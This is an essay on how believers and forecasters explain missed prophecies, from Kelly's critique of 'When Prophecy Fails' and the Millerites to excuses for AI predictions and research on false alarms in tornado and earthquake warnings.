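*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with the researchers' notes, which were sealed until recently, and with UFO magazines of the time. Thomas Kelly is an independent scholar with a doctorate in political science.

The book's argument depends on the group having done little recruiting before the flood date, but Kelly shows that it did a good deal. In April 1954 Martin received messages telling her to spread the news. Others made Charles Laughead responsible for publicity and told Lillian to send copies of the messages to every flying saucer club the couple could reach in the country. According to the book, none of more than fifty editors and publishers printed Charles's first announcement, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine Roundhouse, with a sequel in October. On 18 December, three days before the expected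 flood, Riecken wrote in his notes that the newspaper stories had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

Kelly also accuses the psychologists of judging similar events by different standards. In early December a man came to the door selling cemetery plots, and Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book presents the salesman as an odd incident in a quiet period and the sergeant as a good example of active recruiting.

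The group did not last long after the date. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no leadership and no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Charles Laughead suggested that their spirits might have been lifted. Both Laugheads kept writing and talking about aliens, but Kelly found no sign that they promoted the flood prophecy or the message that cancelled it. Martin later taught new followers as Sister Thedra, and neither the prophecy nor the message appears in the twenty-four volumes of her teachings that they compiled.

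The most damaging part of Kelly's paper concerns the researchers' behaviour. Martin took Riecken for an important spiritual figure, and he encouraged this belief. On the night the saucer was due, Riecken mocked her first attempt to explain why it had not come and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his own doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt, in what became one of the most quoted speeches in writing on dissonance. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from aliens. When a psychologist came to check on the Laughead children, the same observer told her to stop investigating. This only offended her, but she dropped the case when her superiors at the university told her to.

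The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the membership. If a researcher prompted Martin's new message, it is not evidence of how believers cope by themselves, and nobody can know how quickly the group would have broken up without him.

### Whether Kelly overstates the case

Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors misled their readers on purpose. The evidence about recruiting is strong, because much of it comes from notes by the people who denied the recruiting. The evidence that belief ended is weaker. If Martin said she had never expected a physical rescue, and Laughead said that their spirits had been lifted, they may have been giving the prophecy a new meaning so that they could keep believing it. Martin's later books omit the flood, which shows that she stopped promoting the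 story but not necessarily that she stopped believing it.

The historian Aaron Gulyas, who studies belief in UFOs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was rather narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that only the flood prophecy counts. Festinger and his colleagues said that William Miller's followers had been proved wrong about the date of Christ's return, but did not say that they should have given up Christianity. By the same standard, the failed flood prophecy did not disprove Martin's belief in aliens. This seems right as a reply to the book, but three of the main people in the story stayed in the same world of psychic messages for years, which matters to anyone who wants to know what happens to believers.

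The notes show that the researchers left out recruiting they knew about and hid how far they had interfered, but not that they privately thought their theory was wrong. People who expect a certain result can easily read ambiguous events as proof of it, especially after weeks of hard work undercover.

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend the wider theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), which QOSHE reposted from Psychology Today. They point out that Festinger never predicted that disappointed believers always become more fervent, or that they stay that way. They cite an experiment in which Christians read an article saying that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine came to believe more strongly that he was.

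Some of the laboratory evidence is less clear. Sleegers (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, describes the largest study of dissonance so far, a test by 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Researchers asked people to write an essay against their own opinion. Under dissonance theory, those who felt free to refuse should have changed their opinion more, because they could not blame anyone else for what they had written. Participants did move towards the essay's view, but having a choice made no difference. The Harmon-Joneses reply that even participants in the low-choice group felt fairly free. The essays were about tuition fees, so the result matters little for what doomsday groups do. Dissonance may well be real even if groups seldom recruit much more after a date fails.

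### Other groups whose dates passed

Other researchers have watched what groups did after a failed date or searched their records afterwards.

| Group | What it expected | Recruiting afterwards | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Pentecostals (Hardyck and Braden, 1962) | Nuclear war | No increase | Strong in the first weeks |
| Jehovah's Witnesses (Zygmunt, 1970) | The end, on several dates | Fell | The movement survived |
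| An American Baha'i sect (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) | A catastrophe in 1980 | No sign of an increase | Weaker, in a smaller group |
| Dutch Jehovah's Witnesses (Singelenberg, 1989) | The end, in 1975 | Suffered | Some left, but the movement survived |
| Universal Link (Melton, 1985) | A cosmic revelation by Christmas 1967 | No noticeable increase | Leading members gave it a new meaning |

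None of these studies found the increase in recruiting that Festinger and his colleagues described. Their findings on belief differ more. Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied about 135 Pentecostals who went into fallout shelters on 4 July and stayed for 42 days. Kelly cites this as a case in which conviction did not endure. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, cites the same study as evidence of the opposite. He writes that a few hours after the group came out, their leader, Mrs Shepard, gathered them at their church and asked, "Did you have victory?" They shouted that they had, and many testified that the shelters had strengthened their faith. Both readings could be right, since Hardyck and Braden watched the group only for the first few weeks, and people who felt closer after six weeks underground might still have drifted apart within a year.

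J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, thinks a predicted date is only one part of what believers have in a group. They also have friends, rituals and a general picture of how the universe works, which journalists and other outsiders may overlook. So when the date passes, believers rarely conclude that everything else was wrong. According to Melton, they *spiritualise* the prophecy, deciding that the event took place where nobody could see it, and they comfort and encourage each other until the group has recovered. He thinks they don't recruit because they are too busy looking after their own members.

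In a 1999 review, the sociologist Lorne Dawson warned against relying on Martin's group, because so many of its members were researchers, and thought that Festinger and his colleagues had overemphasized recruiting. But he agreed with them that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, complains that scholars had reduced dissonance theory to its claim about recruiting. If so, they may have rejected it too quickly, since recruiting is only one way to reduce dissonance. But a theory that allows believers to seek converts, reinterpret the prophecy or leave is hard to prove wrong.

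Some groups see many predicted dates pass. Balch and colleagues studied the Baha'i sect again in a later paper. Its leader, Leland Jensen, had first predicted that a third of the world's people would die within an hour, followed by twenty years of disasters and God's kingdom on earth by 2000. Between 1980 and 1995 he set twenty dates for the battle of Armageddon or for smaller disasters.

### The groups that left no records

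All of these groups had to last long enough, or be conspicuous enough, for a scholar to notice them. Kelly (2023) argues in a companion article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, that the research therefore suffers from survivorship bias, over-representing the groups that survived.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 groups each set a date, and 80 break up within a year after it passes. Decades later, scholars can find half of the 20 survivors but only one in twenty of the groups that broke up. They would study ten survivors and four failures and conclude that about 70% of groups survive, when the true figure is 20%.

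Kelly also rechecked the cases that earlier reviewers had counted as survivals. Of Melton's five, two had broken up at once, one had lost a great many members, and nobody could verify what had happened to another. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's own group as a survival. Dawson also listed a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, although his source said it no longer existed. Kelly concludes that the most common outcome is that the group ends.

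This is a serious correction, but a group that ends after a failed date may have ended for other reasons. Kelly quotes a historian of the UFO movement who found that some local saucer clubs of the 1950s lasted no more than a few months even without a failed prophecy. To show that failed dates cause groups to end, a researcher would need to compare groups that set dates with similar groups that did not. Members can also keep their beliefs after their group ends, as the Laugheads kept believing in aliens.

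Kelly also finds that groups which base a date on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better afterwards than groups which depend on a leader's private revelations. An obvious explanation is that Bible readers can blame their arithmetic without doubting the Bible, whereas a psychic's followers have to doubt the psychic. The English prophet Joanna Southcott is one exception. She depended on visions, but Melton says that most of her followers stayed after her central prophecy failed.

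### The Millerites

The Millerites are the largest test of these views, and Kelly, Melton and Festinger all refer to them. William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, relied on a verse in the Book of Daniel which says that the sanctuary will be purified after 2,300 "evenings and mornings". He took each of these as a year, counted from 457 BC, and understood the purification to be Christ's return. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gives 1843, but the count should end in 1844 because there was no year zero, so there was a sensible reason to move the date when 1843 passed. The last date, 22 October 1844, became known as the Great Disappointment.

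Many of his followers had acted on the prediction. Some Millerites regarded planting or harvesting crops as a lack of faith. In *When AI Prophecy Fails*, Singler mentions a farmer, Leonard Hastings, who left his potatoes in the ground and said the field would preach for him. A newspaper cartoon showed a smug Millerite hiding in a safe with brandy, crackers and cheese.

Accounts of what happened next differ. *When Prophecy Fails* says that Miller's followers gave up their beliefs and that the movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton disputes this, saying that there are several million Millerites today. He estimates that there were about 50,000 in 1844 and says that most were not ready to give up. In his view, Miller was in a small minority in admitting his mistake.

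Melton is right that the Millerite movement had successors. Hiram Edson had waited with other believers in his barn in New York State, and the morning after the Great Disappointment he led a prayer with the few who had not gone home. While visiting others to encourage them, he came to think that the date had been right but the event wrong. He believed that Christ had entered the inner room of the heavenly sanctuary that day to begin a new task, rather than leaving the sanctuary to come to earth. Believers who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists, who claim 15 million members, according to St. Mary's University. The Jehovah's Witnesses also grew fairly directly out of the movement.

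Melton's claim that most Millerites eventually accepted Edson's explanation is much harder to believe. When the Seventh-day Adventists organised their church in 1863, they had about 3,500 members, or 7% of Melton's 50,000 Millerites, and some of those members must have been new converts. Other Adventist churches also kept former Millerites, so the total who stayed was higher, though nobody counted them. Most Millerites probably left within a few years, many of them for ordinary churches.

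Kelly is therefore right about the typical Millerite, who probably left, and Melton is right that a prophecy can survive its failure by more than a century. A church needs only a few thousand committed people to start again, and those who stay after a disappointment are likely to be the most committed. This also explains why the remaining members later look so sure of themselves. Once the doubters have gone, the group's average conviction can rise even if nobody in it believes more strongly than before. The title of Richard Singelenberg's paper about the Dutch Witnesses, *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff*, expresses the same idea in a believer's terms.

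### Four ways of saving a date

Believers who stay need an explanation. The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt, who also studied the Witnesses, thought that groups could admit a mistake about the date, blame some person or force for delaying the event, or claim that the prophecy had come true at least in part. The cases here suggest a slightly different list:

- They recalculate. After October 1844 some Millerites chose new dates, including one in 1854, and fewer people accepted each one.
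- They say that it happened invisibly. In 1814 Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child called Shiloh, and several doctors agreed that she was pregnant. No baby came, and she soon died. A follower, George Turner, explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven.
- They credit the believers with preventing it. In Martin's message of 21 December, her group's goodness had persuaded God to cancel the flood.
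- They deny that anyone had set a date. When Mrs Shepard's Pentecostals reread their recorded prophecies, they decided that none of them had predicted an imminent attack. They concluded that God had been testing them and using them to wake up a sleeping world.

Groups often combine these responses. When the day passed, Harold Camping, whose followers refused money payable after the Rapture, said that God had judged the world spiritually and that the physical end would still come in October. Turner claimed that Shiloh's birth had been invisible and predicted that the child would return in 1820. He lost his influence when the child did not appear. His rival John Wroe did better by not setting a date for the return.

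Melton thinks groups tend to end up with an invisible event because it cannot fail again. Members only have to admit that they misread the message. *The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), an article about the Greek historian Herodotus and modern believers, makes the related point that believers always blame a failure on an interpretation of the prophecy, never on the prophecy itself. In Herodotus's best-known example, an oracle tells King Croesus that if he attacks Persia he will destroy a great empire. He attacks and loses, and when he complains, the oracle replies that he should have asked whose empire it meant.

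Outsiders can check some of these explanations but not others. Anyone with the original words can see whether they included a date, which is why recorded prophecies and dated web pages are useful. A new date can also be tested, since it can fail like the old one. But nobody can inspect the inner room of a heavenly sanctuary or test whether goodness prevented a flood.

### Excuses that political experts make

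People have these habits outside religion too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them, for example, whether the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power and whether Canada would break up, then went back to them when the answers were known.

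Experts whose confident forecasts had failed were much more willing than the others to accept certain defences. They said the conditions for the forecast had never been met, or an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Some said the event had almost happened. For instance, those who had expected the Soviet Communists to hold on were especially likely to think the hardliners' 1991 coup had nearly succeeded. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, that politics is too unpredictable for one result to mean much, or that overestimating a danger was better than underestimating it.

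In some cases Tetlock had also asked the experts beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was. From their answers he could calculate how much they should change their minds once the outcome was known. The same calculation applies to a forecaster whose date passes without the event. Experts who had been wrong usually changed their minds much less than their earlier answers implied they should. Some also remembered their forecasts as closer to the truth than they were.

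Any of these defences can be true. The 1991 coup might have worked, and an expert who gave an event a 20% chance needs no excuse when it doesn't happen. Tetlock's evidence that the defences are self-serving is that hardly any expert whose forecast had come true volunteered that it had nearly failed, or that an unforeseeable shock had saved it. If the defences simply reflected the role of chance in politics, experts who were right should have mentioned luck about as often as those who were wrong.

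Tetlock found the habit strongest in experts who explained most events with one big idea. He called them hedgehogs, after an old saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. The foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them, forecast better and made fewer excuses.

### The same explanations about AI

Some well-known forecasts about AI have had similar treatment, most often recalculation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and in 2023 he said it would take another ten or fifteen. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. In January 2026 he said that it might arrive by the end of that year, and by 2027 at the latest. His main estimate had moved from 2025 to 2026, which was still within the margin he first gave.

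Hinton's explanation that only the timing was wrong is one of the defences Tetlock describes. It is also partly true, since machines have become much better at reading scans.

Claims that AGI has already arrived unnoticed resemble claims that Christ has returned invisibly. In the October 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time, despite their flaws, already had the generality that matters, and that future historians would recognise them as the first true examples of AGI. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and remarked that it was much less strange than one might expect.

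Altman's essay is closer to what Edson did. Altman had forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and six months into that year he announced that agents able to do real mental work had arrived, although few people outside software had noticed much change in their own work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had no missed date to explain, since neither had staked a reputation on AGI by 2023. Their claim is about a definition, and people can test it against what the models do. It was a stretch in 2023 and is easier to defend for the models of December 2026, though a definition that requires most economically valuable work is still harder to meet. So saying that AGI is already here is an excuse only when the speaker earlier promised something more visible. Edson's followers had expected to see Christ in the sky, and his entry into an inner room was clearly a different event.

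In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Ray Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, counting a prediction as "essentially correct" if it came true within a year or two of the date. Most forecasters do less than this, and he published the details so that others could dispute his ratings. But a margin of two years is generous for a ten-year forecast, and he was the only judge.

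Denials that anyone set a date are common, and the record often favors those accused of setting one. It favors the AI 2027 team in the dispute over its median forecast and Marvin Minsky in the dispute over his magazine interview. Anthropic's statements about AGI by early 2027 are too mixed to settle whether it set a date.

No prominent forecaster seems to have claimed yet that warnings prevented an AI catastrophe predicted to happen by a certain date, perhaps because few of those dates have passed. When more do, some people will make the claim. Unlike the claim that believers prevented the flood predicted for 1954, this one will not be absurd, because governments and companies can slow AI down.

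### Where the comparison breaks down

The religious revisions described here all followed a disappointment, and they either postponed the event or made it invisible. Forecasts about AI have also moved earlier. AI 2027 brought its dates forward three times in 2026 because of new measurements, much as a weather forecaster would on seeing a storm speed up. Dissonance cannot explain these changes, since none of the dates had passed.

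An earlier date can still come from wishful thinking. Someone whose reputation depends on AI arriving soon has a reason to welcome evidence that it will, and may examine it less strictly than evidence against it. One sign of this, similar to the uneven excuses Tetlock found, would be a forecaster dismissing slow progress one year as noise, then treating fast progress the next year as decisive. In 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates later, which suggests that they were not doing this.

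Festinger's conditions also fit most AI forecasts badly. People who fear or hope for AI may meet the first two if they have left university or a well-paid job because of it, and many people online share their views. But the third and fourth require that events can disprove the belief and that the believer recognizes when they have. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance in 2027 has little to explain if it does not come. Only people who were nearly certain would be in Martin's position, and they are also the most likely to have repeated someone else's 20% as a fact.

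An AI prediction that misses its date can still come true later. Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, and one became champion thirty years after that, so people who said in 1968 that he was merely early were right. Nobody who said the same of Miller in 1845 has been proved right so far. The claim that an AI forecast was wrong only about the timing can therefore be tested, provided the speaker says how long to wait before giving up.

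The motives also differ, at least for people who fear AI. Martin's followers wanted the saucers to come, and they lost something when the saucers did not. A person who expected AI to kill everyone by a certain year has good reason to be glad when the year ends, though they may lose their reputation, along with whatever they gave up because they expected to die. People who expected AI to cure their illness by that year would be much more like Martin's followers.

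How AI believers react to a missed date is still mostly guesswork, because nobody seems to have interviewed the same people before and after one. A researcher could ask people now what they expect by the end of 2027, how sure they are and what they have given up because of that belief, then repeat the questions in 2028. The sample would have to include people who leave the forums in the meantime, since Kelly found that research on religion had made the mistake of missing such people. The interviewers would also need to avoid influencing their subjects' beliefs.

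## Whether false alarms cost warners the public's trust

Committed believers usually find a way to explain a missed date, but most people who hear a warning have little invested in it and may stop listening. The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's response to warnings, caused by earlier false alarms. It is named after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who shouts "wolf" when there is none, so that nobody helps when a wolf does come. Much of the research on it is about tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many tornado warnings and most are false alarms.

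### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if nobody confirms a tornado in the area and period it covers. About three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people protect themselves less where it is high.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from similar tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas whose false-alarm ratios differed by one standard deviation. That is roughly the gap between an average area and one with a higher ratio than five areas in six. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, in the area with the higher ratio. Casualty records don't depend on anyone's memory, so this is good evidence that places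 with many false alarms are more dangerous. It is weaker evidence of why, because Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people reacted to warnings.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and asked what they had done. For every ten percentage points on a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter were about 39% lower. If 70% of people took some protective action in one county, about 66% would do so in a county whose ratio was ten points higher.

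Yet the people they interviewed had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, and their ratings did not correlate with their county's actual ratio. Only 11% of the sample responded, disproportionately women and people over 65. A more serious problem is that all 804 respondents lived in 17 counties, so there were only 17 ratios to compare. The model also did not include tornado strength. If a few counties with low ratios happened to have the most violent tornadoes, more people there would have taken shelter for that reason. Trainor and colleagues advise significant caution about their results.

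Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. Their sample was larger than that of Trainor and colleagues. They surveyed 4,162 people online in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and matched them with their counties' warning records for the previous five years. Within the margin of error, the odds that people said they had acted could fall by at most about 6% for every ten-point rise in the ratio, a third of the fall that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

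On average, the respondents estimated that 39% of tornado warnings were false alarms, when the true average was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely both act on them and notice when nothing happens. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, though 44% said they would be more critical of it. They mostly felt relieved and grateful that no tornado had come.

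### Why the results differ

Lim and colleagues asked people to recall how they had reacted to a past tornado alert, while Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent event. People who remember poorly may report what they think they should have done. The county false-alarm ratios in the later survey are also unreliable, because respondents' counties averaged only about 13 warnings in five years. For about 30% of respondents, all of those warnings were false. With so few warnings, a county can reach 100% by chance, and such random error tends to hide a real effect.

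Warnings by phone alert had also become common between the two surveys. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which can rise if people respond too late, even when most of them later say they responded.

None of this explains how a ratio that people cannot estimate could affect what they do. They may become less responsive without keeping count, or the ratio may reflect some other difference between counties. Distrust is easier to see where everyone hears every false alarm. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident now leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the siren. She said that if it sounded again she would wait to find out whether the danger was real, although she knew this was probably the wrong decision.

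An experiment avoids the problem of differences between counties, because the researchers decide who gets the false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington ran one with 354 students, described in PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). The students played a company that had to keep roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Some students received advice on when to salt. In one version, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and in another, 38 of 56 were (68%).

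Students who had more false alarms followed the advice less, trusted the forecasts less and earned less. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate. Lim and colleagues note that in the same experiment, lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Telling students the probability of freezing improved both compliance and earnings more than reducing false alarms did. Students playing for prize money are in a very different position from a family deciding whether to go down to the basement. But this experiment is the only one of the four studies that can show that false alarms cause people to respond less, and it suggests that people will tolerate many of them before they stop listening.

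### The earthquake that did not come to New Madrid

Most tornado warnings come from an official service that people generally trust, but Iben Browning was a business consultant in New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology. Nearly every expert rejected his earthquake warning, yet much of the public acted on it. He thought the pull of the Moon and Sun on the Earth's crust, at its strongest, could set off earthquakes in rock already under strain. He calculated that the pull would peak on 2 and 3 December 1990, and gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 around New Madrid, Missouri, within two days of the peak. Seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000. But three enormous earthquakes had struck the area in 1811 and 1812, so his warning did not sound absurd.

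*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993), written for the US Geological Survey, traces how the prediction became believable. In May 1990 a group of state emergency managers asked a federal panel, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, to assess it. The council at first declined because it thought the prediction scientifically insignificant. It had also declined to assess most of the 300 predictions it had received since 1977. Some seismologists criticised Browning in public, but many kept quiet. In NBR's *Learning from America's Ken Ring moment*, one scientist explains this approach by saying that people may forget a prediction if experts ignore it, while a reply "gives the prediction a certain amount of credibility".

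David Stewart, a geophysicist who ran an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, was more willing to talk. In June he wrote a memo vouching for Browning's record, and in July the St. Louis Post-Dispatch used it for an article headlined "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously". Reporters could now present the matter as a dispute between scientists. In October reporters found out that in the 1970s Stewart had promoted a psychic's prediction of a North Carolina earthquake that never happened.

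The council finally published its rejection on 18 October, a month and a half before the predicted date, showing that almost identical tidal peaks in 1964 and 1982 had passed without a significant earthquake. Browning claimed to have predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989, but in a recording of his talk he said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world. About 110 of these happen every year.

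By then a magnitude 4.7 earthquake in the region had made the prediction feel real, and school closures kept accelerating even after the rejection. Schools closed in five states, many because their funding depended on attendance and they expected pupils to stay at home. Homeowners in Missouri spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance. Weathers (1991), in *How the media covered the “earthquake”*, recalls that the BBC interviewed people at a Memphis beer joint about its "Earthquake Eve" party. On the day, more than 30 television and radio vans crowded into New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people, but no earthquake came.

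The missed prediction alone should not have destroyed Browning's reputation, since one miss at 50% only halves his odds of being right compared with a rival who was sure nothing would happen. He had also given chances of about 50% to earthquakes in Tokyo and California around the same date. A forecaster whose 50% estimates were accurate would miss three independent predictions one time in eight. His method and his false claims about his record were much better reasons to distrust him, and the council had published these reasons before the date.

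### What the scare did to preparedness and trust

Browning's prediction of an earthquake in 1990 led far more people to prepare for one than otherwise would have. Missouri's National Guard and St. Louis's emergency services held drills, and a local Red Cross chapter gave out most of its 230,000 preparedness guides. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas's *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with increasing awareness and preparation in the region. But the interest was partly tied to the predicted date. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before that date and about 50 a day afterwards. Commentators at the time disagreed about whether the scare had taught people to prepare or would make them take the next warning less seriously. Spence and colleagues listed the long-term gains and losses among the questions that still needed study.

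*Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen* (1997) tracked people's opinions after a predicted disaster failed to occur. Some came to find the messages more believable, some found them less believable, and others did not change their minds. This looks more like the divided answers in the tornado surveys than a general collapse of trust.

Scientists blamed the press. One geology professor told Martello, in *Seismologists Grumble About 'Quack' Quake Predictions*, that seismologists were "very angry with the news media", and studies of the coverage suggest they had some reason to be. *Research On Reporting*, from the National Association of Science Writers, describes a survey of journalists who had covered three scientific mavericks, including Browning. Of those who replied, 78% did not find the theories credible, but most of the newspaper stories were more supportive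 than critical. Another study found that five major newspapers had published only eight stories about a scientifically sound forecast of an earthquake that caused $6 billion of damage in 1989. USA Today alone covered Browning's prediction in at least ten issues.

Spence and colleagues also blamed their own profession. Seismologists told reporters that nobody can predict earthquakes, but also that a damaging one was always possible around New Madrid. Both statements were true, but people could take the second to mean that Browning might be right. Officials and shops then seemed to confirm his date by handing out safety leaflets that did not mention that experts had rejected his prediction.

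Memphis State University was the exception, and put a rebuttal in every information pack. Spence and colleagues thought people in the Memphis area were calmer, but they call this impression subjective, and one of them ran the university's earthquake centre. When Ken Ring later claimed to predict earthquakes in New Zealand, scientists there publicly rejected his claims in strong terms. NBR suggested they should have done so sooner.

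### Disasters that people prevent

Forecasters sort outcomes into four boxes. A warning is a hit if the event happens and a false alarm if it doesn't. When there is no warning, the result is a miss if the event happens and an all-clear if it doesn't. This works for tornadoes because a warning cannot stop one. But if a warning leads people to remove the danger, it still goes in the false alarm box, as Jonah's warning to Nineveh would.

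The best-known modern example is Y2K, a two-digit date fault that programmers worked on for more than a decade before the public took much notice, and corrected before 1 January 2000. Governments spent billions of dollars on repairs. A United Nations centre tracked how ready each country was, and Russia and the United States worked together to prevent a fault in either country's early-warning system from causing an accidental nuclear launch. By late 1999 governments were fairly confident there would be no disaster. The public had heard more about the possibility of planes crashing than about the repairs, so when little went wrong, many people decided the whole thing had been a panic.

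Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent far less than the United States on fixing the Y2K bug and also had few serious failures. However, those countries used a lot of software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. The comparison suggests that some of the money was wasted, but it cannot show what would have happened if nobody had done anything.

If governments slowed AI development and no catastrophe followed, nobody could make even that comparison, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the slowdown.

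### Whether AI safety advocates have cried wolf

While chairing a panel on AI at a New York Times conference in December 2024, the newspaper's columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He thought people were starting to discount their predictions because companies keep releasing AI systems that "keep not ending the world". Other critics have made the same charge in Forbes and on social media.

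A writer who sympathises with the advocates looked for the warnings that had supposedly failed, but none of the accusations the writer collected mentioned a specific one. Some were aimed at Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2023 was predicting AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot be proved wrong until 2043. The writer then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong, and concluded that none of the replies contained one.

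The replies did include some embarrassing warnings. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 calculations, because it thought these could threaten humanity's existence if their goals were badly wrong. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, without disaster. Someone else said the protest group StopAI had once claimed that any model above 10^23 calculations risked sudden extinction, and had later removed the claim from its website. The writer could not confirm this but found it believable, and considered it the clearest case of crying wolf. Critics also mentioned OpenAI's decision to delay releasing GPT-2 in 2019, but the company was worried about misuse such as disinformation, not extinction.

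This search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them already shared the writer's views. The writer also decided which replies counted and admitted to setting a high standard. Rode and Fischbeck's collection of dated climate predictions was much more systematic, and nobody seems to have done the same for warnings about AI. Still, the result shows that the people who make the accusation rarely check it.

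Several of the supposed failures were calls for regulation. The March 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause but did not predict a disaster by a particular date. People who want rules for models above a certain size think the risk is high enough to justify them, which can be true even if the risk is only 1%. But when an organisation treats a class of models as a possible threat to humanity, and companies release dozens of them without serious harm, people can reasonably trust its judgement a little less.

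Advocates who call for regulation without predicting a disaster may still damage their reputation. About a third of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined a false alarm as a warning given without good reason. By that definition, a call to regulate a harmless model is a false alarm.

YouGov's polls give little support to Roose's other claim, that people are starting to discount the warnings. The polls show that worry about AI ending humanity has grown among American liberals and held steady among conservatives. But they measure worry, not trust in the people giving the warnings, and news about AI could increase worry while trust falls.

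The writer said that if no AI capable of taking power from humanity appears within about ten years, or by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the advocates cried wolf.

### When a warning is worth a false alarm

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, thinks that advocates concede too much when they hurry to deny that they ever cried wolf, because they seem to accept that raising even one false alarm would be shameful. The boy in the fable lied, but people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who was honestly worried about something that turned out fine. Losing the flock is far worse than running up a hill for nothing, so an honest lookout should raise many false alarms for every wolf.

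A warning is worth giving if the probability of the danger, multiplied by the harm the warning would prevent, is greater than the burden the warning imposes. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as a wasted trip up the hill, the boy who cried wolf should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. If he shouted only when the chance was exactly 1%, he would raise an average of 99 false alarms for every real one, and the village would be no better or worse off than if he had stayed silent.

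If only half the villagers come and they save half the flock, the expected benefit is halved, so the threshold doubles to 2%. This assumes that the total burden of the alarm is unchanged, as it would be if the main expense were a siren or an emergency crew. If the only burden is the trouble of those who come, it is halved as well, and the threshold stays at 1%.

With a cry-wolf effect, a false alarm also weakens the response to later warnings. Suppose another wolf is certain to come later, and a false alarm now would reduce the response to it by 10%. If a trip counts as a loss of 1 and the flock is worth 100, the weaker response counts as a loss of 10. The boy incurs that loss of 10 only if there is no wolf this time. So if *p* is the chance of a wolf now, shouting is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 1 + 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 10%. The table gives the same calculation for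 other losses.

| Response lost after a false alarm | Lowest chance of a wolf at which shouting pays | False alarms for every wolf at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99 |
| 1% | 2% | About 50 |
| 5% | 5.7% | About 17 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 17.5% | About 5 |

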